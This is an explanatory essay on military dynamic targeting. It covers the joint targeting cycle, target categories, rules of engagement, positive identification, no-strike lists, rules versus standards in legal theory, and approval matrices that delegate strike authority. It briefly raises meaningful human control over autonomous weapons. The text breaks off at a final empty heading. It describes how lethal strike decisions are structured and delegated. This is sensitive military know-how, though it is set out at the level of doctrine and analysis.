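# Dynamic targeting and the guidance set in advance: how fast strikes are decided before the target appears

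## Planned strikes, unplanned strikes and what connects them

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against, rank the choices and match each one to a weapon or other means. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says targeting starts before anyone uses force and is as much a process as an event on the battlefield. It therefore treats the common use of the word for the final act alone, such as an aircraft hitting a building, as too narrow.

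Dynamic targeting is the part of this process that deals with targets a force found or selected too late for its scheduled plan, or whose status has changed since. A typical case is a missile launcher that has just driven out of hiding. The force may have minutes to strike it, which is too little time to work out from scratch whether launchers matter, how sure the crew must be of what it sees, how many civilian deaths would be too many and who may give the order. Commanders have to answer such questions beforehand. Their answers make up the advance guidance, which is everything fixed before the target appears that governs whether and how the force may strike it.

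Most public knowledge of dynamic targeting comes from doctrine, the manuals in which armed forces set out how they intend to operate. The main American text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, which covers operations by several services under one commander. Its latest public edition dates from 2018. The Joint Chiefs revised it in 2024 and again in April 2026 but have released neither revision, so the current wording may differ. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* goes further into air operations. The Air Force replaced that edition on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new one has 50 revised definitions and reinforces dynamic targeting "as a process rather than a mission type", which suggests the basic idea has survived.

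NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) is public too. The United States attached ten reservations to it, including one that preserves its right to follow American doctrine when it takes part in coalition targeting. The detailed American procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution. All of these texts describe what staffs ought to do, so evidence of what units actually do has to come from elsewhere. The joint publication is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

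### The joint targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases. The central figure is the joint force commander, the officer who commands the land, sea, air and other forces in an operation.

1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent: the commander states what the operation is for, which targets matter most and what the force may do to them.
2. Target development and prioritization: analysts study the enemy's systems, pick out possible targets, check them and rank them.
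3. Capabilities analysis: planners work out which weapons or other means would have the wanted effect on each target.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment: the commander approves the ranked list, and staffs assign forces and sensors to it.
5. Mission planning and force execution: units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Combat assessment: analysts judge whether the action had the intended effect and what should follow.

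A staff may work on several of the phases at once. It also compiles lists that remain in use beyond a single day's operations: a list of validated targets, a list of restricted targets, and a no-strike list. The American definition of a target covers any entity that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for action. This includes individuals, organizations and things that exist only on a computer network, as well as buildings and vehicles.

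### The daily order and the targets that miss it

In an air campaign, this work leads to the air tasking order, in which the air headquarters assigns missions for a set period, normally 24 hours. Preparing one order usually takes 72 to 96 hours. The U.S. Air Force says it takes this long because aircraft and crews have to be available and in position, and because the other services have to fit their needs into the same plan.

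Because a new order takes effect every day, the staff usually has about five in progress. On a Thursday, crews fly Thursday's order while the staff finishes Friday's, chooses targets and weapons for Saturday's and sets the objectives for Sunday's, and analysts are still assessing Wednesday's. If somebody spots a launcher on Thursday morning, it is days too late to add it to Thursday's order, and the launcher may well have moved before Sunday's takes effect.

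Simple lateness is only one reason a target may miss the order. Analysts may have known about it for months without anyone nominating it, or it may have been nominated but ranked too low to make the cut. Planners may have expected it to be out of reach that day. Permission can arrive late, or a change in the battle can raise a target's priority overnight. A target already in the order can also change status, for instance because friendly troops have moved and the boundaries for safe fire have moved with them. Once the headquarters has published the order, a section called the combat operations division makes the adjustments and treats the targeting decisions among them as dynamic targeting.

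### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting means choosing and preparing targets early enough to schedule the strike, or an on-call mission, in a published order. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that the force found or selected too late for the scheduled plan, or whose status has changed since. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish the two primarily by timing and recognize two types of target under each.

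| Type of target | Category | What the force has settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Deliberate | The target, the action and the time |
| On-call | Deliberate | The action, but not the time |
| Unscheduled | Dynamic | The target is on a list, but nobody has planned to strike it in this period |
| Unanticipated | Dynamic | Nothing about this particular target, which is on no list |

The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate "deliberate" with "fixed" and "dynamic" with "mobile". Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets because the tasking cycle is flexible enough to include them. A fixed target such as a bridge can also become a dynamic target. In the Air Force's example, a land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a set time to trap the enemy. If the enemy advances faster than expected and is about to use the bridge for an attack, the commander may want to change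 the target's status, and the strike no longer fits the schedule.

On-call missions are the clearest example of how planning and improvisation mix. Planners prepare the action and set aside the forces, but leave the exact target or timing open. In one Air Force example, a force watches a building that becomes a target only when a particular person, group or piece of equipment arrives. The prepared mission can then go ahead. The Joint Chiefs class such targets as deliberate because staffs plan against them in advance, but note that units will normally use dynamic methods to carry out the strike.

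The joint publication describes a 2003 operation in Afghanistan that went much the same way, although it does not label the operation on-call. An American-led task force in the Sami Ghar mountains had prepared almost everything except the place and time of the strike. It had ranked one target for a lethal strike, watched it long enough to establish a pattern of movement, broadcast radio warnings telling civilians to avoid the area, and drafted its press releases. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. The force assessed the likely collateral damage against its higher command's standing requirements, and an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. By the military's own count, the attack killed eight enemy personnel.

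The label "time-sensitive target" applies to targets in both categories. It refers to a target or type of target that the joint force commander has ranked as important enough to divert forces to at once. Mobile ballistic missiles are the standard example, because the force knows that they exist but not where they are. The Joint Chiefs write that units normally have to strike such targets dynamically, but also, in the same publication, that staffs must fully anticipate them and plan for them in advance. Both are possible because staffs plan for the type of target before the force finds a particular launcher.

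### How the earlier phases bind the later strike

Dynamic targeting takes place within phase five of the cycle, as a compressed sequence of six steps from finding the target to assessing the result. By then the force has what the first four phases produced. Phase one supplied the priorities, the criteria for identifying targets and the rules of engagement, which are directives stating when, against whom and within what limits a force may fight. Phase two supplied the target lists and the no-strike list. Phases three and four supplied an analysis of which weapons suit which targets and a pool of aircraft with known loads. A commander can revise the guidance during the operation, but otherwise a crew that finds a launcher works within limits that others set days earlier or before the war.

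On this basis the U.S. Air Force held, in the edition it has since replaced, that dynamic targeting has the same steps as deliberate targeting but different timing. Somebody still has to nominate the target, develop it, strike it and assess the result. It added that the time between detection and attack can shrink greatly if commanders have stated their objectives, priorities and intent "before targets are even identified". When a commander has already answered a question, staff only need to check against a list or a threshold, and they can run several checks at once.

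Before targets appear, planners divide the ground into reference boxes so that everyone describes locations in the same terms. They keep strike aircraft on alert with tankers to refuel them, have bombs loaded on fighters whose main job is air defence, and predict where targets are most likely to emerge. They also agree how to hand a target to another service if aircraft cannot reach it.

The Air Force offers no measurements to support its claim about speed, though the mechanism is plausible. The claim about substance needs more qualification. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general intelligence standards to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but they accept that a force may know a dynamic target in less detail before striking it. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. In deliberate targeting, planners often have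 time to gather much more than that minimum.

How much the earlier phases contribute also depends on the target. The Joint Chiefs expect every target except an unanticipated one to come from deliberate targeting, so analysts may have been building a file on a target of opportunity for years. An unanticipated target has no file, so someone has to evaluate it on the spot, and the advance guidance can supply only general criteria and limits.

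NATO uses the term "combat engagement" for action outside self-defence when the situation is too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting. Rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict still apply, but the targeting procedures do not. Dynamic targeting is therefore faster than deliberate targeting but slower than combat engagement.

### Doubts within the US Army

The doctrine assumes that units make the plan and then depart from it where they must, but some Army writers think that many units hardly use the plan at all. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors headquarters staffs, draws on the Army's Warfighter exercises, in which such staffs practise large-scale war. He reports that divisions uniformly set aside their deliberate plan on the day of execution and then find and strike targets dynamically. He adds that some commanders do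 not believe in the deliberate process and consider it unachievable and inflexible.

Odom also thinks the doctrine distinguishes poorly between deliberate and dynamic strikes. Suppose a staff selected a target for action, but a different sensor found it and a weapon assigned to something else destroyed it. That strike could count as either under the official definitions. He is right that the boundary is blurred, and asking which parts of a strike people had settled beforehand is probably more useful than arguing over its label.

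He does not conclude that units should always stick to the plan. In his account, deliberate targeting lets a division deal with more targets, while dynamic targeting is more accurate in the sense that weapons go where the enemy is rather than where a planner predicted. But dynamic targeting also requires extra coordination, during which targets escape, and often means using a second-best combination of weapon, munition and angle of attack. Non-lethal means are hard to include. These differences in the quality of the strike are hard to reconcile with the Air Force's view that only the timing changes.

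Rodriguez (2024), in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, argues more strongly for planning. Rodriguez, an Army warrant officer, complains that leaders sometimes misread targeting as strictly dynamic. The planning table that should pair each important target with a location, a sensor and a weapon then loses its purpose. The cell that coordinates air and ground fire has to arrange on the day what planners could have arranged earlier, and it loses targets in the meantime. If this is correct, neglecting planning slows unplanned strikes.

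The evidence on both sides is thin. Odom relies on exercises and gives no counts, and Rodriguez wrote his paper for an Army course. Divisions would struggle to settle the matter from their own records because, according to Odom, they do not track the results of deliberate and dynamic strikes separately. A division that drops its schedule loses the preparation that ties particular sensors and weapons to particular targets, but it still has its rules of engagement and no-strike list.

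### The question of control

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The people who activate it may have decided what type of target it should attack, where and for how long, but they need not know which object it will hit or exactly when.

Meaningful human control is a disputed standard for how much human influence an attack needs to be acceptable. A strict reading requires a person to assess each target shortly before the weapon strikes it, while under a looser reading careful limits set in advance can be enough.

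Dynamic targeting bears on this dispute because armed forces already rely heavily on decisions that people made before the target appeared. Such a strike involves both advance judgment, which commanders, lawyers and planners exercise when they write the guidance, and judgment at the strike, which people exercise between detecting a particular target and hitting it. The central question is whether advance judgment gives people real control over a later strike by itself, or only while someone can still look at the particular target and refuse. The answer matters more as AI shortens that final check, and most of all where a machine takes it over.

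## Describing a target before anyone has found it: criteria, priorities and rules of engagement

Before the force has found a particular missile launcher, a commander can describe launchers in general, rank them against other kinds of target and state the conditions under which the force may fire on one. Nobody can approve a strike on a particular launcher until the force has found it. The descriptions, rankings and conditions form the part of the advance guidance that governs what the force may strike. Commanders decide separately who must approve a strike and how many civilian deaths that person may accept.

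U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002) gives a short example of such guidance, for an imaginary force that has to protect a friendly country's leaders and keep its sea lanes open. The commander designates three kinds of target as time-sensitive: ships, military or civilian, that are laying mines; enemy special operations forces; and enemy weapons that can hit the capital. The commander wants the force to find them quickly and destroy them. The example names no particular ship, unit or launcher, so it can apply to a vessel first seen that morning.

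### Four categories of dynamic target

The U.S. Air Force sorts dynamic targets into four categories:

- Time-sensitive targets that the joint force commander has designated.
- Component-critical targets, which matter greatly to the commander of one part of the force, such as its land or naval component, but which the joint force commander has not accepted as time-sensitive.
- Planned targets whose status has changed.
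- Other emerging targets that commanders think worth striking, as long as this takes nothing away from a higher priority.

All four types of target go through the same steps, and the Air Force holds that they differ only in priority. A component-critical target therefore needs the same identification and legal checks as a time-sensitive one, but has lower priority for aircraft. A land commander who thinks that priority is too low can ask the joint force commander to raise it.

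Designating a target as time-sensitive can change how much risk the force will run, as well as which target it deals with first. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only the joint force commander may make this designation, which includes accepting a higher risk to strike the target. The commander may even direct forces to act against certain high-risk targets wherever they appear in the area of operations. One of the Joint Chiefs' examples is a newly detected ship approaching the force with weapons of mass destruction on board.

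### Importance without urgency

In 2002 U.S. Joint Forces Command advised commanders to use the term "time-sensitive" only for targets that truly need immediate action, not for those that are merely mobile or lucrative. The term seems to have been used more broadly since. The U.S. Air Force reports that it also covers high-priority targets with no particular deadline, such as a higher headquarters or a communications node. The Air Force fears that this will confuse staffs and distort their decisions about whether and how to strike. Because the label suggests urgency, a staff might send the nearest aircraft to strike a headquarters that will still be there tomorrow, when a better weapon could be ready.

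Some American doctrine, including the Air Force's, therefore uses "critical target" for a target that the joint force commander ranks highly, whether or not it is fleeting. The usage has not settled, though. In their 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define critical targets as ones that require an immediate response because they endanger friendly forces or offer a lucrative opportunity. This is very close to the handbook's 2002 definition of a time-sensitive target, so the joint definition hardly separates importance from urgency, unlike the Air Force's.

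A staff can avoid the problem by recording urgency separately. The Joint Chiefs want analysts to record, among other features of a target, how long it will stay in one place and how long it will remain recognizable as a threat before it blends in with everything else. A launcher about to disappear into a tunnel may be just as important as a headquarters that will stay in its bunker for weeks, but the launcher is more urgent.

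### Lists and tables for the land battle

Land forces rank and describe targets with their own working documents. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staffs, explains the main ones in its student guide.

The staff first identifies the things the enemy commander needs to succeed, called high-value targets. It then picks out those whose loss would most help its own plan, called high-payoff targets. If the enemy needs bridging equipment to cross a river, the equipment is a high-value target, but destroying it has little payoff for a force that wants to let him cross and then cut him off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that time-sensitive and component-critical targets are usually special types of high-payoff target.

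The high-payoff target list gives each target a priority, a category and a short description, and the priorities can change between phases of the operation. The attack guidance matrix is a table that adds when to attack each target, with which weapon and to what effect, with a column for remarks such as whether someone must assess the damage. For example, the matrix might require artillery to destroy rocket launchers as soon as anyone finds them but reserve supply vehicles for a planned strike. Because the matrix covers both planned targets and targets of opportunity, its entries may describe a target specifically or in general terms.

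The Joint Targeting School warns that even short entries such as "suppress", "neutralize" and "destroy" are subjective, and that the commander must make sure the staff understands them the same way. Default values in software for artillery and other fire support make this harder.

Staffs also use target selection standards to decide whether a report is good enough to act on. If the report is accurate and recent enough for an attack, it is treated as a target. Otherwise it is a suspected target, which someone has to confirm first. The required accuracy depends on the weapon. In the school's example, cannon artillery needs the position of an enemy battery to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft can work with an error of one kilometre, presumably because the crew can search for the battery on arrival. A worksheet records which sensor made the report, how old the report may be, whether a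 second source has confirmed it and who cleared the target.

The delivery standards matrix settles the most in advance. For each high-payoff target and each phase, it sets criteria for the accuracy of the location, the size of the target, its activity and the time of the report. According to the school, forces "automatically" engage a target on the list that meets these criteria. Here "automatically" means that people read a table and need no new decision from the commander about whether such a target is worth attacking. The stated aim is to let the lowest possible level make the choice. Elsewhere in the guide, the school says its decision table for time-sensitive targets is a tool that cannot replace an understanding of the guidance behind it. A staff in a hurry may find it hard to follow both instructions.

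### What a diverted aircraft leaves unstruck

The U.S. Air Force advises planners to express a dynamic target's priority relative to the target the force may have to give up for it. If two fighters on their way to a bridge turn aside to hit a launcher, they may not reach the bridge that day, so diverting them makes sense only if the commander ranks the launcher above the bridge. The same applies to sensors, since a drone that goes to watch a launcher cannot photograph the results of yesterday's strike.

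Ranking targets in advance spares the duty officer a judgment that he or she is badly placed to make. The importance of a bridge, for example, may depend on where the land commander wants to trap an enemy division next week. The people who ranked the targets knew the plan and could consult the land component, whereas the duty officer has a few minutes and two aircraft with limited fuel. If launchers rank higher, the officer can divert the aircraft from the bridge to a launcher, record that the bridge is still standing and pass it back to the planners for a later order. When an aircraft breaks down, the staff can use the same ranking to decide whether to send another to its target at once or wait.

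But the ranking puts launchers before bridges without specifying by how much. From the ranking alone, the officer cannot tell whether hitting one launcher is worth leaving four bridges intact, or whether a poor chance of catching a launcher is better than a near-certain hit on a bridge. Targets also depend on one another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make the whole list ineffective. If the enemy can use any of three bridges, diverting a strike from one may waste the strikes on the other two.

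A high place on the list does not guarantee a strike either. When a draft list holds more targets than the force can reach, staffs draw a cut line under those it will probably engage. The Joint Chiefs describe this line as an estimate of resources, which time-sensitive targets and changing priorities can upset during the day. Keeping aircraft on alert helps because they have no scheduled target to abandon, but the commander gives up whatever else they could have struck.

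### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are best understood as conditional permissions. They allow a force to attack a certain kind of target if certain facts hold, perhaps only with certain weapons or with a particular officer's approval. These permissions are separate from priorities. A force may be allowed to attack supply vehicles but leave them alone all week because it has more important targets. Even its most important target is off limits until the conditions for attacking it are met.

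According to the U.S. Air Force, rules of engagement may be stricter than the law of war but never looser, so a crew that obeys them should also be obeying the law. Some of the extra limits are political. For instance, a government may forbid lawful attacks on power stations because it expects to run the country's electricity supply after the war.

American forces work under several layers of rules. Standing rules cover self-defence and give a general framework, theatre rules reflect the politics of a region, and operational rules cover a particular campaign. Further restrictions may appear in target folders, daily special instructions, amendments to orders or the artillery annex of a plan. The Air Force concedes that the formal rules of engagement should mention all of these but do not always. Allies also have their own rules. In Afghanistan, NATO and American rules applied in the same area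 at the same time, and operators were responsible for knowing which governed each mission. To strike quickly, forces need someone to have gathered all these rules before the target appears.

Opinions differ on how detailed the rules of engagement should be. The Air Force wants them simple and clear, and warns against making them too specific or restrictive. U.S. Joint Forces Command thought that in small operations, where political concerns weigh most, a force shows restraint best if its first set of rules covers most of the situations it expects. Detailed rules work better in the cases their drafters foresaw, but they are longer and harder for a pilot to remember.

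### Attack on status and attack on conduct

Rules of engagement permit attack on two main grounds. The first is status: the person or object belongs to a force that the competent authority has declared hostile. Under the public part of the American standing rules, which dates from 2005, troops may attack members of such a force without first seeing them do anything threatening. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks is a lawful target on this ground, but one who has surrendered or is out of action through wounds is not.

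The second ground for using force is a person's conduct, regardless of which organization he belongs to. Under the same standing rules, troops may respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against them or those they protect, or to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. This permission lapses when the threat ends.

The 2002 sample guidance describes special operations forces by membership and minelaying ships by activity, and it states that the ships may be civilian. The third entry, weapons that can reach the capital, is described by capability. The guidance ranks these targets but does not permit attacks on them, so the rules of engagement must still provide a ground for attacking each one.

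Whether a target is defined by status or by conduct determines what the crew must find out at the time of the strike. If it is defined by status, someone has already decided that the organization is an enemy, and the crew has to establish that the person or object belongs to it. If it is defined by conduct, the crew has to interpret behaviour as it happens, and the advance guidance can do little more than define which behaviour counts.

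### Positive identification

Both grounds require positive identification. For aircraft, ships and vehicles, much of the identification is technical. The U.S. Air Force lists visual recognition, electronic signals, and systems that interrogate an aircraft to determine whether it is friendly. It describes three levels of knowledge about a contact: whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent, which its course relative to friendly forces may indicate. Intent can change a target's rank, since a contact that turns towards the fleet may become time-sensitive.

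Identification also has a legal side. The card that coalition land forces carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined positive identification as a "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Troops who lacked that certainty had to ask the next higher commander. The definition covers both what the object is and whether the force may lawfully attack it. A crew can be sure it is looking at a pickup truck without knowing whether the truck is a military target.

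The card did not define "reasonable certainty" as a percentage. A crew combining a video image, an intercepted call and a local informant's report has no agreed way to calculate one, so a number would seem more precise than it was. But without a number, two careful crews can reach different answers from the same evidence.

### No-strike and restricted targets

The no-strike list records what a force must not attack, including hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. The law of war protects most of these, but a site can also be listed because of rules of engagement or to avoid trouble with another government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that it is not a target list, because nothing on it is a target, and that staffs should update it continuously. A strike cell that checks coordinates against the list depends on the right buildings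 having been entered at the correct locations.

Everything on the restricted target list, by contrast, is a valid target, but commanders allow attacks only within stated limits. A force must get consent from the headquarters that set a limit before exceeding it. The Joint Chiefs give the example of mobile phone masts that the enemy uses but friendly forces also need. A restriction might rule out cluster munitions or require a call to another agency. It can also apply to only part of a target. The U.S. Air Force explains that if a military site stands next to a school, the target folder may forbid the aim points nearest the school or permit only certain weapons there.

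A site's place on the no-strike list does not protect whatever the enemy puts beside it. The Air Force notes that an anti-aircraft missile system next to a hospital can still be attacked when self-defence requires it. In other cases, a senior commander may specify who must approve the strike. The hospital itself stays protected, and the force has to take account of the harm that attacking the missile system would do there.

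### Approving a named target and approving a type

When commanders approve a named target, they approve a strike on one person, building or piece of equipment. Analysts can build a file on the target and ask intelligence agencies whether the file characterizes it correctly. A board can then check the target against the commander's guidance and the law. If the target is a warehouse, the people who approve it can look at photographs of the warehouse and the street outside.

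Commanders often approve time-sensitive targets by type, which means they approve a description. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the joint force commander to validate either a target or a set of targets. The commander can judge whether launchers as a class are military, dangerous and worth diverting aircraft for before anyone can tell whether a particular vehicle in a village is a launcher, or who lives next to it. U.S. Joint Forces Command even recommended guidance broad enough for staffs to add unforeseen types quickly when they appear, in which case the commander will not have considered the type itself.

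After a named target is approved, the crew must still confirm that it has found the right warehouse or the right man. The facts may also have changed since the approval, for instance because families have moved into the building. The crew is then checking an existing judgment about a particular target. When only a type of target has been approved, the crew or its headquarters must decide for the first time whether a particular object belongs to that type. It is disputed whether approving the type still gives the commander control over each strike.

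Much guidance lies between the two. The on-call mission against a building combines a named place with a type of object, because the building becomes a target only when certain equipment arrives. A force may also approve all vehicles of one named enemy unit as targets, which narrows the type without identifying any single vehicle.

### Rules and standards

Guidance also differs in whether it is worded as a rule or a standard. When the guidance is a rule, such as "No strikes within 500 metres of a hospital", its author has already decided the matter, and the crew only has to find the hospital and measure the distance. The author of a standard, such as "reasonable certainty", says what kind of judgment to make and leaves someone else to make it in each case.

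The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A legislator writing a rule sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour before anyone drives, whereas a standard bans excessive speed and leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write because someone has to investigate and choose the number, while standards take more work to apply because drivers must guess what a court will think and the court must decide each case. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be worth the extra initial work where similar cases come up often, since that work then serves for all of them.

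This partly explains the documents used in fast targeting. A force that expects hundreds of reports about enemy artillery gains a great deal by fixing a 150-metre accuracy limit once, but would gain little from writing a detailed rule for a kind of target that may appear once in a war. In Kaplow's courts, however, a judge applies a standard after the event, with evidence and argument from both sides, whereas a crew applies it before the event, in a few minutes, and the person it concerns cannot object. Leaving judgment until later therefore has greater disadvantages in targeting, and the temptation to turn standards into rules is stronger.

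H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, showed why such rules never remove judgment entirely. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they have clear cases but also borderline ones, where there are reasons both for and against applying the word. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart traced the difficulty to legislators' inability to foresee every combination of facts, which also leaves their aims partly undecided. When they banned vehicles, they wanted a quiet park but had not yet considered how much quiet they would give up for a child's amusement.

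The 500-metre rule has the same weakness. It clearly covers a city hospital with a thousand beds, but it is less clear whether it covers a tent in which two nurses treat the wounded, or a former hospital that soldiers now use as a command post. The drafter may not have considered whether to measure the distance from the outer wall or the centre of the building. Even where the wording is clear, the result can be poor. The rule forbids firing a small missile at a launcher in an empty field 450 metres from a hospital, but not dropping a very large bomb 510 metres away. Hart also recognized that following a rule strictly means deciding future cases before knowing what they will be like.

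The Joint Targeting School shows how staffs might try to reduce a standard to a rule. For non-lethal action in a peace operation, it suggests defining a hostile crowd as more than 25 people who carry sticks or other weapons and whose leaders direct them by radio or mobile phone. Soldiers can check these features quickly, but a football crowd with flagpoles and stewards with radios might also meet the definition, and twenty men with petrol bombs would be too few to meet it.

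Commanders can apply either a rule or a standard to a named person or to a type of target. They can approve a strike on a named man subject to a rule, such as a ban on striking him in a built-up area, or a standard, such as reasonable certainty that it is him. They can define a type by measurable features or by a phrase such as "any system that threatens the capital". Guidance is least specific when commanders approve a type and define it by a standard. The people conducting the strike must then decide both what the words mean and whether the object fits them.

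### A launcher, an armed man and a lorry

A missile launcher is the easy case for advance guidance. The U.S. Air Force sets out the American legal view that military equipment is by law a military objective, so nobody has to show that destroying a particular launcher would bring a definite advantage. If the authorities have declared the enemy's armed forces hostile, the crew also need not wait for the launcher to fire. The commander has already ranked launchers among the target types, the selection standards specify how accurate and recent the report must be, and the staff can check the no-strike list within moments. The crew must still establish that the vehicle is a launcher and not a decoy or a fuel tanker, and someone must assess the danger to people nearby.

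Even here, the wording can affect whether a target qualifies. Joint Forces Command's list of typical time-sensitive targets refers to loaded launchers, which excludes an empty one returning to the depot, even though it may fire again that night. Under the sample guidance about weapons "capable of engaging" the capital, a staff could argue for or against including it. The commander's purpose suggests an answer, but someone has to work it out while the launcher is still on the road.

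The second case is a man with a rifle stopping cars at a roadside checkpoint while a drone crew watches. He is probably on no list, so any approval must cover a type of target rather than a named person. "Armed man" is too broad a type, since police officers, village guards and members of friendly militias all carry rifles. If the rules permit attack on members of a certain armed group, the crew needs evidence that he belongs to it, and video may not distinguish him from a policeman. In the campaign against Islamic State, where several armed groups also fought one another, the rules depended on which adversary the force was facing, so a crew had to identify such a man before it knew which rules applied.

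His conduct may not help much, because stopping cars is not an attack and raising a rifle towards a driver may be a threat or a routine gesture. A commander could replace the standard of hostile intent with a rule, for example that anyone who points a weapon at a friendly convoy within 100 metres shows such intent. That would allow a quick decision in one situation, but it would also apply to a frightened guard who mistakes the convoy for bandits. The people watching this man still have to make most of the judgment about him.

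The Air Force sets out the American position that an object containing military objectives is itself a military objective. A lorry full of rockets is therefore a valid target and a lorry full of flour is not, but they look the same from the air. The main difficulty is knowing what the lorry carries. Hart's borderline cases matter less here, because nobody doubts that a rocket is a weapon. Whether the crew can strike depends on how much evidence amounts to reasonable certainty. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. The rule doesn't specify how much information the crew needs to overcome that presumption.

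Under the target selection standards, this lorry is a suspected target, and the normal response is to keep watching. If many such lorries use the same road, a commander may want a rule instead. It might permit attack on any lorry that leaves a known arms depot at night, provided that a drone has followed it without a break and a second source confirms the cargo. Crews would then decide faster and more consistently. But the depot may also receive food, and the second source may be repeating the first. Whoever writes the rule decides how strong the evidence must be for every lorry on that road without having seen any of them.

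## Approval matrices, casualty ceilings and delegated authority

After a drone crew has found a launcher that fits the commander's description, identified it with enough certainty and checked that it is not on a protected site, someone still has to order the strike. The power to give that order, called engagement authority, is held at a set level of command and sometimes delegated downward. Staffs decide beforehand who holds it and record this in an approval matrix, a table that lists the priority, conditions, risk limits and approving officer for each target type.

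### A published matrix, column by column

The Joint Targeting School recommends five columns for a matrix of time-sensitive targets: priority, target type or function, desired effect, approval authority and acceptable risk level.

The priority column contains the commander's ranking. In the next column, staffs can describe a target by what it is, such as a mobile ballistic missile, or by what it does, such as threatening the capital. A row based on function can cover a weapon nobody expected.

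The desired effect may be to destroy the target or only to disable it temporarily. The choice affects the risk to people nearby, because jamming a radar for an hour doesn't endanger them, but destroying it requires a warhead. The approval column names the post whose holder can authorize the strike. The last column states how much unintended harm that person may accept before having to ask someone more senior or call off the strike.

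None of the approval matrix's five columns covers evidence, so a duty officer who reads only the relevant row will learn who may approve a strike but not how sure that person must be.

The stated purpose is speed, since subordinate commanders can look up what the joint force commander wants instead of consulting him about every time-sensitive target. The entries can change during a campaign. The air headquarters drafts a daily directive for the air component commander, who runs the joint force's air operations. According to the Joint Targeting School, the directive should rank the categories of time-sensitive target and state when planned missions may be diverted to them, and it may also include rules of engagement and acceptable risk levels. The school values this guidance partly as a restraint that makes the force less likely to strike every new target simply because it can.

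Completed matrices from real operations are hard to find, and the school's own example is notional.

### From the joint force commander to the aircrew

The joint force commander can delegate engagement authority to the air component commander, who can pass it to the director of the air operations centre. The director or the approval matrix may allow an aircrew to attack without further approval once stated release criteria are met. For example, the criteria might require that a radar is transmitting, that the crew can see it inside a named area and that no civilians are nearby. The crew then decides whether the criteria are met.

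There is no standard distribution of these powers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) expressly lets the commander organize the force and carry out the mission as he thinks best. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command, he may assign authority over time-sensitive targets by area, by mission, or by a combination of the two. Under assignment by area, authority belongs to whoever commands the area where the target appears.

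The same handbook advises commanders to delegate authority as far down as possible, to the command post that has the best picture of the situation and can talk directly to the unit that will fire. The argument is that every extra level takes time, and that officers further up work from a summary of what others have seen. The component commander keeps overall responsibility.

In its 2001 procedures, which U.S. Joint Forces Command reprinted, U.S. European Command wanted the authority to strike held at a level low enough for speed but high enough for the holder to deal effectively with the other components. An artillery officer may know exactly where a launcher is but not that another service has a reconnaissance team hiding beside it. European Command therefore normally gave the authority to a component commander, chosen according to who had most of the forces, what the operation was for and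 where the enemy was.

"The best picture" can refer to different kinds of knowledge. A pilot may have the clearest view of the vehicle, while the operations centre has the no-strike list, the intercepted calls and a lawyer. The joint force commander may be the only one who knows that ceasefire talks begin in an hour. Before delegating to whoever knows most, the commander has to decide what kind of knowledge matters for that type of target. The crew's knowledge is probably what matters for a radar in open country, but probably not for a general travelling through a capital city.

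Delegation matters most when communications fail. The U.S. Air Force wants airmen trained to carry out their mission when cut off from higher-level decision makers. A crew that is cut off can use only the authority it already has. If it received no release criteria before take-off, it must either let the target go or exceed its orders, unless it is acting in self-defence.

### When a strike needs several approvals

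A matrix with one approving officer in each row can hide a longer process. In 2001, U.S. Forces Korea divided the decision into three, and U.S. Joint Forces Command reproduced the electronic worksheet that staffs used:

1. One designated authority in each component nominated the target for joint attack, after checking that the information about it was good enough.
2. The component in whose area the target lay authorized the attack.
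3. The component that controlled the chosen weapon cleared the attack to proceed.

The person who gave final clearance accepted the risk of civilian harm, friendly deaths, losses and failure, or had to ensure that control measures were in place to prevent them. That person could also defer or reject the strike, which sent the worksheet back to an earlier stage. The system kept a history of each target so that analysts could later see who had decided what.

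In some task forces under U.S. Central Command, who approved a strike depended on the weapon as well as the target. When an Army ballistic missile was available, an officer announced an alert in the operations centre, and a reaction team gathered at the map. The team included a lawyer, an airspace officer, someone from special operations and the officer in charge of the centre's watch. After a short briefing, the senior member approved or refused the launch. If no missile was available, the team did not meet, and staffs handled the target through the routine process at a faster pace.

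The team's form had a line for "automatic re-attack criteria", meaning the least damage that would count as success. It seems the team could set the conditions for a second strike before the first one, which would save time if the missile missed. But by then people near the target would have fled or come out to help the wounded, so the team's estimate of the danger would be out of date.

### Acceptable risk as an order

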